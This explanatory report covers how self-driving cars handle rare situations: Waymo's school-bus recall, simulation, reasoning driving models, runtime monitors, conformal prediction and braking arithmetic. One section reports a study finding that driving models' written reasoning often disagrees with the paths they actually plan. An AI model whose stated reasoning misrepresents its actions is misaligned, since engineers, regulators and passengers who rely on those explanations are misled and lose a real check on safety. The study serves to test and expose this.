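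In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo says its cars have received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That may mean later changes succeeded, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and police don't cite every car that passes a bus.

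The school-bus rule is simple, and millions of drivers encounter it every school day. If fixing a car's response to it took months, even with a regulator and a school district watching, then recording a rare situation is only the first step towards handling it. Retraining the model or releasing new software may also change behaviour that used to be correct.

### Simulated scenes

Simulation lets engineers test a car in situations its fleet has never recorded. The simplest kind replays a recorded drive with changes, such as a pedestrian who steps out a second earlier. Generative simulators can create a scene from scratch.

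In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive video worlds. Waymo's version produces camera images and matching lidar data, so the driving software receives something like its normal input. Engineers can control a scene by changing what the car does, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or describing what they want in words. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road. Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of video, so it can depict things that no Waymo car has recorded.

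This is a real improvement on waiting for a car to encounter an elephant. It also suits problems like the school buses, because once engineers know of a failure, they can test every new release against hundreds of variations of it. But someone first has to request the scene, and engineers who had just watched a moose test in Sweden would probably not have asked for an animal that hops. They could have the simulator generate scenes at random, but it would then draw on what was common in its training data and would have its own long tail of rare situations.

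The generated scene must also be accurate in the ways that matter to the car. Hail in a video can look convincing to a person while the simulated lidar reflections are wrong. A simulator trained on few lidar recordings of heavy rain might not reproduce the extra points that appeared in the British tests. Other details, such as how far a car slides on hailstones, don't show in an image. If the simulator gets these details wrong, a car may learn to handle hail that behaves differently from real hail.

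This problem is more obvious in older simulators. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that sensor data from CARLA, a widely used research simulator, differs greatly from real data. More realistic rendering takes a lot of computation and can introduce visual errors. Waymo also validated its school-bus fix before releasing it, though the recall notice doesn't specify how, and the violations continued.

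### Common sense in place of precedent

People learn to drive without experiencing every kind of hazard. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A driver infers that a child may be following it and slows down, even if they have never seen this happen. If a car could make the same inference, it would not need a recording of a child chasing a ball. A much smaller number of facts about balls, children, floods and animals would cover the million kinds of situation.

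Large AI models trained on text and images from the internet already hold many such facts. A *reasoning model* for driving starts from one of these models. It writes an explanation of the scene, perhaps with the planned actions, and then produces a path for the car. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model should respond when an accident blocks the road and the car in front moves into the oncoming lane. The model should infer that traffic in both directions is now sharing that lane, and instruct the car to proceed cautiously.

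Besides recognising what is in a scene, however, a self-driving car must locate objects precisely and predict how they will move. When Huang and colleagues tested general-purpose models on their clips, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about the layout of a scene. But when asked for an object's coordinates, it was close enough only 2.4% of the time. Smaller models reached about 50% after extra training on the clips, but they still almost never predicted another road user's path over five seconds to within a metre.

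### Do the cars do what the models write?

Wagner and colleagues tested whether reasoning models act on their own explanations. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded over two years on streets and highways in south-western Germany. Most show road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving or overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each scene comes with an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and some instructions are deliberately impossible to follow. A model receives images, the instruction and the first four seconds of the car's path, and has to plan the remaining five seconds.

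They tested ten reasoning models on 400 of the scenes. Four were built for driving, three for robots and other physical tasks, and three for general use. The driving models used their normal form of reasoning and images from all the cameras. The other six received only the front view and were asked to explain the situation and the intended steering and acceleration before giving a path.

To measure coherence, the researchers compared four actions in each scene: the steering and the acceleration during the first three seconds, and the same two during the last two seconds. A small language model converts each part of the written explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The stated action is the one whose reference embedding is most similar:

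stated action = the action c for which cos(z, μ_c) is largest

Here z is the embedding of the text, μ_c is the reference embedding for action c, and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. Simple rules then classify the actions in the planned path. Suppose a model's text describes slowing down and steering slightly left, then holding speed and going straight, but its planned path goes straight at constant speed throughout. Two of the four actions match, so the coherence is 0.5.

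The planned path gets a separate score from 0 to 10. A path like the expert driver's can score up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction up to 4. A crash scores 0. Wagner and colleagues also used a simple mathematical model of a car's motion to convert the actions stated in each explanation into a path, and scored that path too.

| Model | Scenes in which all four actions matched | Score of the model's own path | Score of the path built from its stated actions |
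|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

The explanation and the path disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. A single mismatch among the four actions counts as a disagreement, so these figures are less extreme than they look. On average, models carried out 50% to 77% of their individual stated actions. Some mismatches were narrow, since the average for Alpamayo 2 rose from 56% to 67% when the second-closest reading of the text also counted as a match. But the classifier misreading the text can't explain most of the result, because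 it was about 99% accurate on reworded English descriptions of the actions. The general-purpose models were similarly inconsistent when they reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

For eight of the ten models, the path built from the stated actions scored higher than the model's own path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason well but fail to carry out their plans. Molmo2-ER's gain is large, but GPT-5.6 Luna's is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also somewhat favours the stated actions, because the researchers had tuned the motion model on 500 other scenes from the same dataset, while the reasoning models had no such tuning.

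The two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia, are the exceptions and also the best planners in the test. Their paths were better than their stated plans. Wagner and colleagues then hid the written reasoning from the part of the model that produces the path, and the scores rose slightly, by 0.12 and 0.04. When they instead made the reasoning increasingly random until it was nonsense, the paths remained mostly sensible. The models seem to choose a path largely from the images, with little influence from the written reasoning.

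In this test, an explanation that mentioned a hazard and a decision to slow down often did not mean that the car would slow down. Such an explanation could falsely reassure an engineer, a regulator or a passenger, and a safety check based only on the explanation could not establish whether the plan was safe.

Reasoning models may still cope better with rare scenes than other end-to-end models. Wagner and colleagues tried three non-reasoning models, which scored between 2.74 and 3.52 out of 10. Three of the four reasoning driving models in the test scored higher than all of these, though the best score was only about 5. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

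### Reasoning before the drive, or during it

Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning more cleanly by training versions of one planning model on the same clips, with and without written explanations of where objects were, why the driver acted as they did, and what would have happened otherwise. Together, the three kinds of explanation raised the planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, although the model wrote nothing while it drove. Having the model write out its reasoning before each plan gave no further benefit. In a comparison using only explanations of decisions, the model scored 70.2 and took 1.7 seconds per plan with written reasoning, and scored 70.9 and took 0.2 seconds without it. At 45 mph, a car travels about 34 metres in 1.7 seconds. So explanations seem to be most useful for training, which again requires someone to find and label the scenes.

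Both of these tests are *open-loop*, meaning the model proposes a path for a recorded scene and nothing in the scene reacts to it. If the model slows down half a second late, the delay has no effect on what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives a simulated car, other traffic can respond, and errors build up.

Gao and colleagues' SteerVLA divides driving between two models. One examines the scene and writes a detailed instruction, such as to slow down sharply and move slightly right. The other produces the path from the instruction and the camera image, but does not receive the reasoning behind the instruction. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, SteerVLA scored 90.71 for completing routes without violations, 4.77 points more than the best earlier system in the comparison. On 11 long-tail scenarios, including construction zones and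 accidents, its advantage was 8.04 points.

About 2.9 of the 4.77 points came from dividing the work between two models, and the other 1.9 from more detailed instructions and reasoning in the training data. This supports Wagner and colleagues' suggestion that written actions should directly control the car, with conventional software or a simpler model carrying them out. The car is then more likely to follow the written instructions, including mistaken ones.

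The test conditions were quite different from real driving. SteerVLA used one forward camera and learned from driving in the same simulator that tested it, so its long-tail scenarios were probably closer to its training data than a first hailstorm would be for a real car. It also took 2.51 seconds to produce each plan, while the simulation called for 20 plans a second. The simulation could pause for each plan, but a real car at 30 mph would travel about 34 metres in that time, so it would need a faster way to recognise that something was wrong and start slowing down.

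## How can a car tell that it does not know?

A driving model that needs two and a half seconds for each plan is too slow to be the first to detect a problem, so a separate *runtime monitor* checks during driving whether the system is still working within its competence. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups monitors by what they examine, using the example of aircraft that land by camera. Some check the operating conditions, such as the weather. Others compare the model's input with its training data, or look for odd behaviour in the model's outputs and internal state. A weather check would miss a kangaroo on a clear day. A comparison with the training data should flag it, but a check of the model's output might not, because the output could look normal.

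### Calibrated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the confidence percentage that a classifier already produces. *Calibration* is how closely this confidence matches how often the classifier is right. If a calibrated classifier labels 1,000 objects with 80% confidence, about 800 of the labels should be correct. Engineers test calibration on labelled recordings by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's accuracy with its confidence.

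Since networks tend to be overconfident, engineers often apply a correction called temperature scaling. They divide all of a classifier's scores by the same number before converting them into percentages, and choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy on recordings held back from training. Confidence then matches accuracy on average for objects like those in the recordings. Dividing the kangaroo's scores of 6, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in "car" from 99.1% to 88.3%. But a real car with the same scores would also drop to 88.3%, so the correction doesn't help to tell them apart.

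Corbière trains a second neural network to estimate how far to trust an image classifier. Suppose a training image shows a cyclist, and the classifier gives 70% to car, 20% to cyclist and 10% to pedestrian. Its confidence is usually measured by the highest probability, 70%, but the 20% it gave the correct category is a much better warning of the mistake. The correct category isn't known during driving, so the second network learns to predict the probability the classifier gives it from the image. In tests on photographs and street scenes, these predictions identified the classifier's mistakes better than the usual confidence did. Corbière developed a separate measure for objects that fit none of the classifier's categories.

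Engineers can also skip the percentages and use the raw scores. One such measure, called energy, is:

energy = −ln(the sum of e^(score) over all categories)

Scores of 6, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −6, while scores of −4, −9 and −10 give about +4. The softmax formula gives the top score in each set a probability of 99.1%, but the higher energy correctly marks the second set as a poor match for everything on the list.

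These calculations take almost no time. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) timed several of them on lidar scans, and they added at most 0.25 milliseconds to the 51 to 180 milliseconds that the networks already needed. How well they work depends heavily on the network. When a lidar point on an unknown object was compared with one on a known object, the unknown point had the lower softmax confidence 79% of the time with one network and 26% of the time with another. The second network was therefore usually more confident about the unknown object, and did worse than guessing, which would score 50%.

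### Ensembles and dropout

An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2022) uses one to predict the paths of other vehicles. Its models have the same structure and training data, but each starts from different random values. Training pulls their predictions together where examples are plentiful, but where examples are scarce, the starting values still affect the predictions, so they spread out.

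To separate disagreement from other doubt, engineers use *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question to which a model answers "yes" with probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 bits when the model is certain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the standard way to split it:

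entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models + disagreement

The average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when every model agrees. The disagreement stands for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that four models judge whether a shape at the roadside is an animal:

| Probability of "animal" from each model | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
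|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

A car that used only the average would treat the first two cases alike. When all four models give 0.5, this suggests that the picture is ambiguous, perhaps because the shape is half hidden in the dark. More training would not help much, but a better view might. When two models give a probability near 1 that the shape is an animal and the other two give one near 0, the training data was not enough to determine the answer.

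The last row shows how an ensemble can fail. If the shape is an animal, all four models are wrong with high confidence, and the car cannot detect the error from their answers. This can easily happen because the models learn from the same recordings and so have the same gaps.

Ensembles also require more computing. Ten models need about ten times as much as one, although Zhou and colleagues' ensemble of small models still ran ten times a second on a single graphics card. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with fewer resources. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their internal units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If the switching continues during driving, the same image produces a slightly different answer on each pass, and engineers treat the spread of answers like disagreement between models. The car stores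 only one model but must run at least part of it many times.

Some researchers question whether disagreement measures a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes a simple linear model with too little data to determine its answer. In that model, the spread of the ensemble's predictions depends on the size of the random starting values. Doubling those values quadruples the variance, even though the data has not changed. So an engineer can't treat a figure like 0.92 bits as an absolute measure of what the ensemble doesn't know, and has to set the alarm threshold separately for each ensemble. In this example, the spread still ranks inputs correctly, which is mostly what a monitor needs, because it grows with the part of the input that the training data doesn't cover.

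Noisy situations may be a bigger problem for driving. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that entropy-based estimates of disagreement can become almost random when the situation itself is uncertain, as it often is in traffic. It favors splitting the variance of the answer instead. In the example above, the total variance is 0.25 whenever the average is 0.5. Disagreement accounts for none of it when the models all give 0.5, and for 0.24 when they are split. Both methods lead to the same conclusion here, but the variance split avoids some known mathematical faults of the entropy split.

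### Distance from the training data

Another way to find unfamiliar objects is to measure how far they lie from familiar ones, as in Koopman's picture of dots. Engineers measure this distance using a network's internal features, the lists of numbers it calculates on the way to its answer. Similar objects tend to have similar features. Comparing raw pixels would work badly, because a change in the light alters every pixel.

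de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, speed up a method of this kind. It works as follows:

1. A general-purpose vision network divides the camera image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and converts each patch into a list of features.
2. During training, the method groups the patches of each category, such as road or car, into 1,000 typical examples called prototypes.
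3. During driving, it measures the distance from each new patch to the nearest prototype of every category, and combines this with the score that a classifier gives the patch for that category.
4. It then works out what share of ordinary patches in the category fit as badly as the new one, or worse.
5. The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest of these shares.

For example, if a patch fits the road category best, but only 3% of ordinary road patches fit that badly, its anomaly score is 0.97. A patch gets a high score only if it fits no category well. The method doesn't need examples of strange objects.

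The original version processed only about four images a second on the kind of computer a car might carry, even with a small vision network and reduced images. At that rate, a car travelling at 45 mph moves almost five metres between images. De Martino and colleagues moved the scoring to the graphics processor and optimised the whole program, reaching up to 75 images a second, three times their target.

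However, an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily harder to drive in than a familiar one. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether unusual features could predict the failures of VAD, an end-to-end planner. They counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it hit another road user that the human's path would have avoided. By this measure, the planner failed on 31% of 5,119 frames. When a failed frame was compared with a successful one, the failed frame had the more unusual features only 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as chance.

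A small network trained on past failures picked out the failed frame 90% of the time, using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Adding the planner's internal features did not clearly improve the results.

Novelty scores might still catch a kangaroo. The test frames came from much the same kind of city driving as the training data, so few of them can have been truly strange. The learned monitor was also trained on many examples of failure, which it would not have for a first hailstorm. Some of its success came from recognizing turns, where the planner's heading is more often wrong. On sharply curved paths, its predictions of heading errors were close to chance. Novelty scores did better for a different model, which draws a map of the lanes, and picked out the worse frame 73% of the time. But a car that relied on novelty alone would get little warning of many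 ordinary failures.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far produce a number, and someone still has to decide how large a number should cause concern. *Conformal prediction* sets that threshold from data. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers, just large enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, describe the usual procedure:

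1. Collect n labelled examples that the model did not train on. These are the calibration examples.
2. Give each one an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct category.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the share of misses that the engineer will accept.
4. For a new object, keep every category whose error score is no higher than the threshold.

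With 99 calibration examples and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.8, and the model gives a new object a 55% chance of being a pedestrian, 35% a cyclist and 10% a car. The error scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90. Only the first two are below the threshold, so the set contains pedestrian and cyclist, and the planner should allow for both.

The procedure comes with a guarantee:

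probability that the set contains the correct category ≥ 1 − α

If the new object comes from the same source as the 99 calibration examples, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold. This holds even for a bad model, although a bad model produces larger sets. The same method works for distances. If the 90th smallest error in 99 predictions of a pedestrian's position is 1.5 metres, a circle of that radius around the next prediction will contain the pedestrian at least 90% of the time. Once engineers have found the threshold, applying it takes almost no computation.

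But the 90% is an average over all cases. If 99% of objects are ordinary and the sets contain the right answer for 91% of them, the overall rate is still about 90% even if the sets are wrong for every rare object. In tests on photographs, Liu and colleagues found that the sets tended to contain the right answer more often for common categories than for rare ones. They reduced the imbalance by adjusting the scores, but in one test with a 90% target, the typical gap between a category's rate and the target fell only from 19.0 to 15.9 percentage points.

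*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test where a tenth of the images were corrupted. Standard conformal prediction reached its 90% target overall but fell short on the images where the classifier was least reliable, which is where a car would most need the larger set.

The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category, but rare categories have few calibration examples. With a 90% target, the rule needs at least nine examples of a category to give a finite threshold. With fewer, it must include that category in every set, however unlikely the category seems. And if "kangaroo" is not on the model's list, no set can contain the right answer. A classifier that assigns the kangaroo image a 99.1% probability of being a car would produce a set containing only "car", which would wrongly suggest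 that it is certain.

The guarantee also assumes that new data resembles the calibration data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees collapse when the driving environment changes, for instance with traffic density, visibility or local habits. Such a change can also reduce the number of misses. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of path prediction in which the researchers calibrated on traffic slower than 5 metres per second and then applied the threshold to faster traffic. The sets contained the true path 99.8% of the time, above the 90% target, because fast vehicles follow straighter and more predictable paths. This kind of error makes a car too cautious. Calibrating on fast traffic and then driving among slow vehicles might well make the sets miss the true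 path too often, and a car entering unfamiliar conditions cannot know which kind of error to expect.

Engineers can add a safety margin. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves that if the new conditions shift the errors by no more than some amount, adding that amount to the threshold restores the guarantee. If hail made predictions of a pedestrian's position at most half a metre worse, a 2-metre circle would give the same guarantee in hail that the 1.5-metre circle gave without it. But engineers have to know this half-metre limit beforehand, and they can't learn it from recordings without hail.

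### Checks on the sensors

All of these methods depend on the sensor readings. If water on the lens completely hides a pedestrian, the road may look empty and a monitor may detect nothing unusual. So the car also needs to check the sensors themselves, by comparing their output with what they should produce.

Software can check a camera by measuring how sharp its image is and comparing it with images from a few minutes earlier. Tesla's camera-based system has a monitor for poor visibility. Software can check lidar and radar against objects whose positions are on the map. If the map shows a wall 80 metres ahead and the wall's echo is missing or far too weak, the sensor's range has probably fallen. The car can also compare its sensors with each other, since a vehicle that appears on radar but not on lidar suggests a fault in one of them. These checks take little computing compared with a large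 neural network.

In the British weather tests, the radar echo collapsed during the downpour. Checking the radar against a known target would have revealed this, whereas the rain rate and the number of lidar points were poor indicators.

Each of these checks has gaps. An open road may have no mapped objects within range, and fog blurs distant scenes even when the lens is clean. Spray can impair cameras and lidar together, so that both wrongly show an empty road. A car can also misunderstand the scene when its sensors are working. In Tempe, the sensors reported no faults while the software kept changing its classification of what was in front of the car.

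### Test results

Researchers usually compare detectors of unknown objects by their false-alarm rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the lidar points or camera pixels on unknown objects, then measure what share of the ordinary points or pixels it wrongly flags.

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) created a lidar test for detecting it. They placed objects such as chairs, buckets and a surfboard on quiet roads and drove past at up to 50 km/h. They also included a few objects they came across in normal traffic. None of the object types appeared in the training data. The test set has 51 recordings.

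DriveOSS, the collection by Yan and colleagues, includes night, rain and snow as well as clear weather. Its unknown objects include ladders, cardboard boxes and shopping carts. The table compares results from these lidar tests with those from three collections of camera images.

| Test | Sensor | Method | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| STU | Lidar | Dropout, 50 passes | 82% |
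| STU | Lidar | Largest raw score | 81% |
| STU | Lidar | Ensemble of three models | 58% |
| STU | Lidar | Training with artificial debris | 3.3% |
| DriveOSS | Lidar | Best score added to an existing network | 46% |
| DriveOSS | Lidar | Best method based on features | 33% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Camera | A leading method from 2022 | 41% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Camera | A leading method from 2026 | 2.5% |
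| Fishyscapes, small obstacles | Camera | A leading method from 2025 | 0.06% |
| Lost and Found, road area only | Camera | Distance from prototypes | 1.8% |
| Lost and Found, whole image | Camera | Distance from prototypes | 70% |

The simple methods did badly on STU. One network labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle, with high certainty. The ensemble did better than dropout, which Nekrasov and colleagues attribute to disagreement between models that were each confident in their own predictions.

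The 3.3% false-alarm rate comes from Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They made artificial debris by raising random patches of road into irregular lumps in the training scans, and trained the network to flag them. They also corrected for scans having far more points on roads and buildings than on things like bicycles. The improvement is large, but a scan has about 100,000 points, of which perhaps a few dozen belong to an unknown object. At 3.3%, the detector would wrongly flag about 3,300 points in each scan.

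Grouping neighbouring flagged points into objects removes much of this noise but loses some real objects. Li and colleagues' method found only 26% of the unknown objects in the test, where a detection counted if it overlapped the object by at least half. The simple raw-score method found the same share but made many more false detections. A rougher outline might still be enough to make a car slow down, so the method would probably be more useful than the 26% suggests.

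Even the best method did poorly on DriveOSS. Yan and colleagues set its threshold on one group of recordings and applied it to another. Of all the points that the method flagged or that lay on an unknown object, only about 1% met both conditions. Adding cameras did not reliably help. In one network, camera images raised the score for labelling ordinary objects from 35 to 48 out of 100 in recordings without unknown objects, but lowered it from 31 to 28 in recordings with them.

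Results from cameras look much better. *LARAD* (2026) reports the fall from 41% to 2.5% on SegmentMeIfYouCan, and *OoDDINO* (2025) reports the 0.06% on Fishyscapes. But these tests are small. The part of SegmentMeIfYouCan used for the figures in the table has 100 test images, collected from the web, and the obstacle test in Fishyscapes has 275.

Camera tests also commonly count only the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues counted the whole image, their method's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 70%, because it flagged so much of the surroundings. A car could limit its search to the road, but it would first have to work out where the road is, and it would then get no warning of a deer among the trees.

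None of these tests covers the whole long tail. Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately left out unusual events such as collisions and unexpected behaviour by other drivers. A road worker holding a stop sign would not count as an unknown object either, because the person, the pole and the sign are all familiar.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms if novel scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is novel, and a monitor catches 95% of the novel scenes but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones. In a million scenes, 100 are novel, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. About 99% of the 10,094 alarms are therefore false.

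If the car assessed one scene per second, it would have a false alarm about every 100 seconds. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 ordinary scene in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. They could raise the threshold, but the monitor would then miss more novel scenes.

The alarm is still informative because it raises the chance that the scene is novel from 0.01% to about 0.9%, almost a hundredfold increase. That justifies a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator and leaving a larger gap, but not an emergency stop, which would be needless about 99 times out of 100 and would put following drivers at risk each time.

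A mild response also gives the car time to collect more evidence. If a second monitor with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, the chance that the scene was novel would rise to about 47%. Stronger braking would then be easier to justify. Real monitors are rarely that independent, especially if they use the same camera. Repeated alarms from one monitor add even less evidence, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and will often cause the same mistake. Checking for repeated alarms still helps to filter out brief glitches.

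*AutoAgent0* (2026), a study of simulated driving, describes a monitor that responds in stages. It measures the planner's uncertainty among its 32 best candidate paths. When uncertainty is high, the car first slows at 2.5 metres per second squared along its planned path. It continues to a stop only if the alarm persists for ten updates or the car has already slowed almost to a standstill. A one-second false alarm would slow the car by less than 6 mph, compared with almost 16 mph if it braked at 7 metres per second squared.

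The case for a mild response applies only when the alarm signals novelty and nothing else. If the lidar shows something solid 20 metres ahead in the car's lane, the car should brake hard, even if it can't identify the object.

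## How should doubt change a car's speed and path?

A car that can't stop within the distance it can see may hit an obstacle however well its software responds. Its stopping distance is:

d = vt + v² ÷ (2μg)

Here v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes take hold, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), and μ is the grip between the tyres and the road. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

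A car travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) needs about 70 metres to stop, given a one-second reaction time and a dry-road friction coefficient of 0.7. If hail covers the road and the coefficient falls to 0.3, the car needs about 131 metres. The 0.3 is an assumption, and grip on fresh hail could be better or worse. A thin layer of ice can cut grip to a third or a quarter of its dry value.

Engineers can also turn the formula around to find the highest speed at which a car can stop within the distance s that its sensors reliably cover:

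v = μg × (√(t² + 2s ÷ (μg)) − t)

With 60 metres of reliable sight and a grip of 0.3, the highest safe speed is about 16 metres per second, or 36 mph. In the British weather researchers' example, heavy rain cut a camera's range to 20 metres. With that range and the same poor grip, it would be about 8 metres per second. These speeds are safe only if the obstacle is standing still. An oncoming car would need part of the same 60 metres to brake.

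The car doesn't know the friction coefficient μ exactly. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, suggest that it could apply its brakes occasionally to check how well they work, though they say this needs much more development. The car would also learn little about an ice patch further on from a check on one stretch of road.

### What a lower speed gains

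Suppose an obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead on the hail-covered road. A car travelling at 25 metres per second brakes as hard as it can and still hits the obstacle at about 20.5 metres per second. If it starts at 20, it hits at about 12.8, and if it starts at 16, it just stops in time. Slowing from 25 to 20 beforehand therefore cuts the impact speed by almost 8 metres per second and the impact energy by about 60%, because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed, while the brakes can remove only a fixed amount of energy per metre.

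A lower speed also gives the car longer to look. Suppose the road is dry in the National Academies committee's example of an unidentified object 100 metres ahead. At 25 metres per second, the car has about 1.2 seconds before it must brake hard to stop in time. At 16 metres per second, it can stop in about 35 metres, so it has about four seconds. By then, the object looks twice as large in the camera image as it does when the faster car must brake. Even if the closer look doesn't reveal what the object is, the slower car can still stop sooner or hit it less hard.

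### When slowing is worth the delay

Slowing down has costs, so a planner needs a rule for when to do it. A simple one is to slow down when:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the car will cause harm if it keeps its current speed, H is the harm that slowing would prevent in that case, and C is the harm from slowing, including everyone's lost time and the risk of a rear-end collision. The smallest p that justifies slowing is C divided by H.

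These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. A gentle slowdown delays the four people in this car and the cars behind it by five seconds each. An emergency stop delays them by 30 seconds each. Their time is worth $20 an hour. The gentle slowdown leads to a $20,000 rear-end collision once in 100,000 times, and the emergency stop does so once in 500.

| Response | Harm avoided if the danger is real | Cost of responding | Smallest probability that justifies it |
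|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slowdown | $200,000 | $0.31 | 1 in 650,000 |
| Emergency stop | $250,000 | $41 | 1 in 6,100 |

Most novelty alarms are false and most unfamiliar scenes are harmless, so suppose an alarm means only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash. On average, the gentle slowdown would then prevent $20 of harm at a cost of 31 cents, while the emergency stop would prevent $25 of harm but cost $41, doing more harm than good.

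The planner should also compare each response with the next milder one. If the chance of a crash were 1 in 3,000, an emergency stop would be better than carrying on, but it would cost about $40 more than the gentle slowdown and prevent only about $17 more harm. With these figures, the emergency stop becomes the best choice only when the chance of a crash exceeds about 1 in 1,240.

A car's estimate of p may be badly wrong, since monitors are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes. Slowing gently can still be worthwhile when the error is large. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, ten times smaller than the estimate, the slowdown would still avoid $2 of harm at a cost of 31 cents. Whether an emergency stop is worthwhile depends much more on the accuracy of the estimate.

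The rule could still make a car intolerably slow if its engineers set p too high everywhere. Koopman and his co-authors consider a street lined with parked cars. If a self-driving car treated each one as certain to hide a child about to run out, traffic would be permanently gridlocked. They propose that the car adjust its expectations to the context. It would expect few children in the middle of the night and more when some are playing nearby. If a ball rolled into the street, it would slow to a very low speed. In near-freezing weather, it would slow down before a bridge even if its sensors had detected no ice. Such cues let the car slow down before there is anything unusual for a monitor to detect.

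### From slowing to stopping

Slowing is the mildest of several possible responses to doubt. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, uses the term "control strategy" for these responses. Its examples include a temporary speed limit, collision avoidance, remote help and a stop. The table gives one reasonable way to match responses to triggers.

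| Response | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Slow down | The sensors see less far, grip may be poor, or something ahead is unfamiliar |
| Widen gaps | Grip is uncertain, spray hides the vehicle ahead, or another driver is behaving oddly |
| Ask a remote helper | The car can wait safely but can't interpret the scene, such as a road worker's gestures |
| Reroute | The road ahead is flooded, closed or outside the operational design domain, and the car can still turn off |
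| Pull over | The car can still drive a short way, but a sensor is failing or the weather is about to exceed its limits |
| Stop in the lane | The way ahead is blocked, or the car can no longer see or steer well enough to reach a better place |

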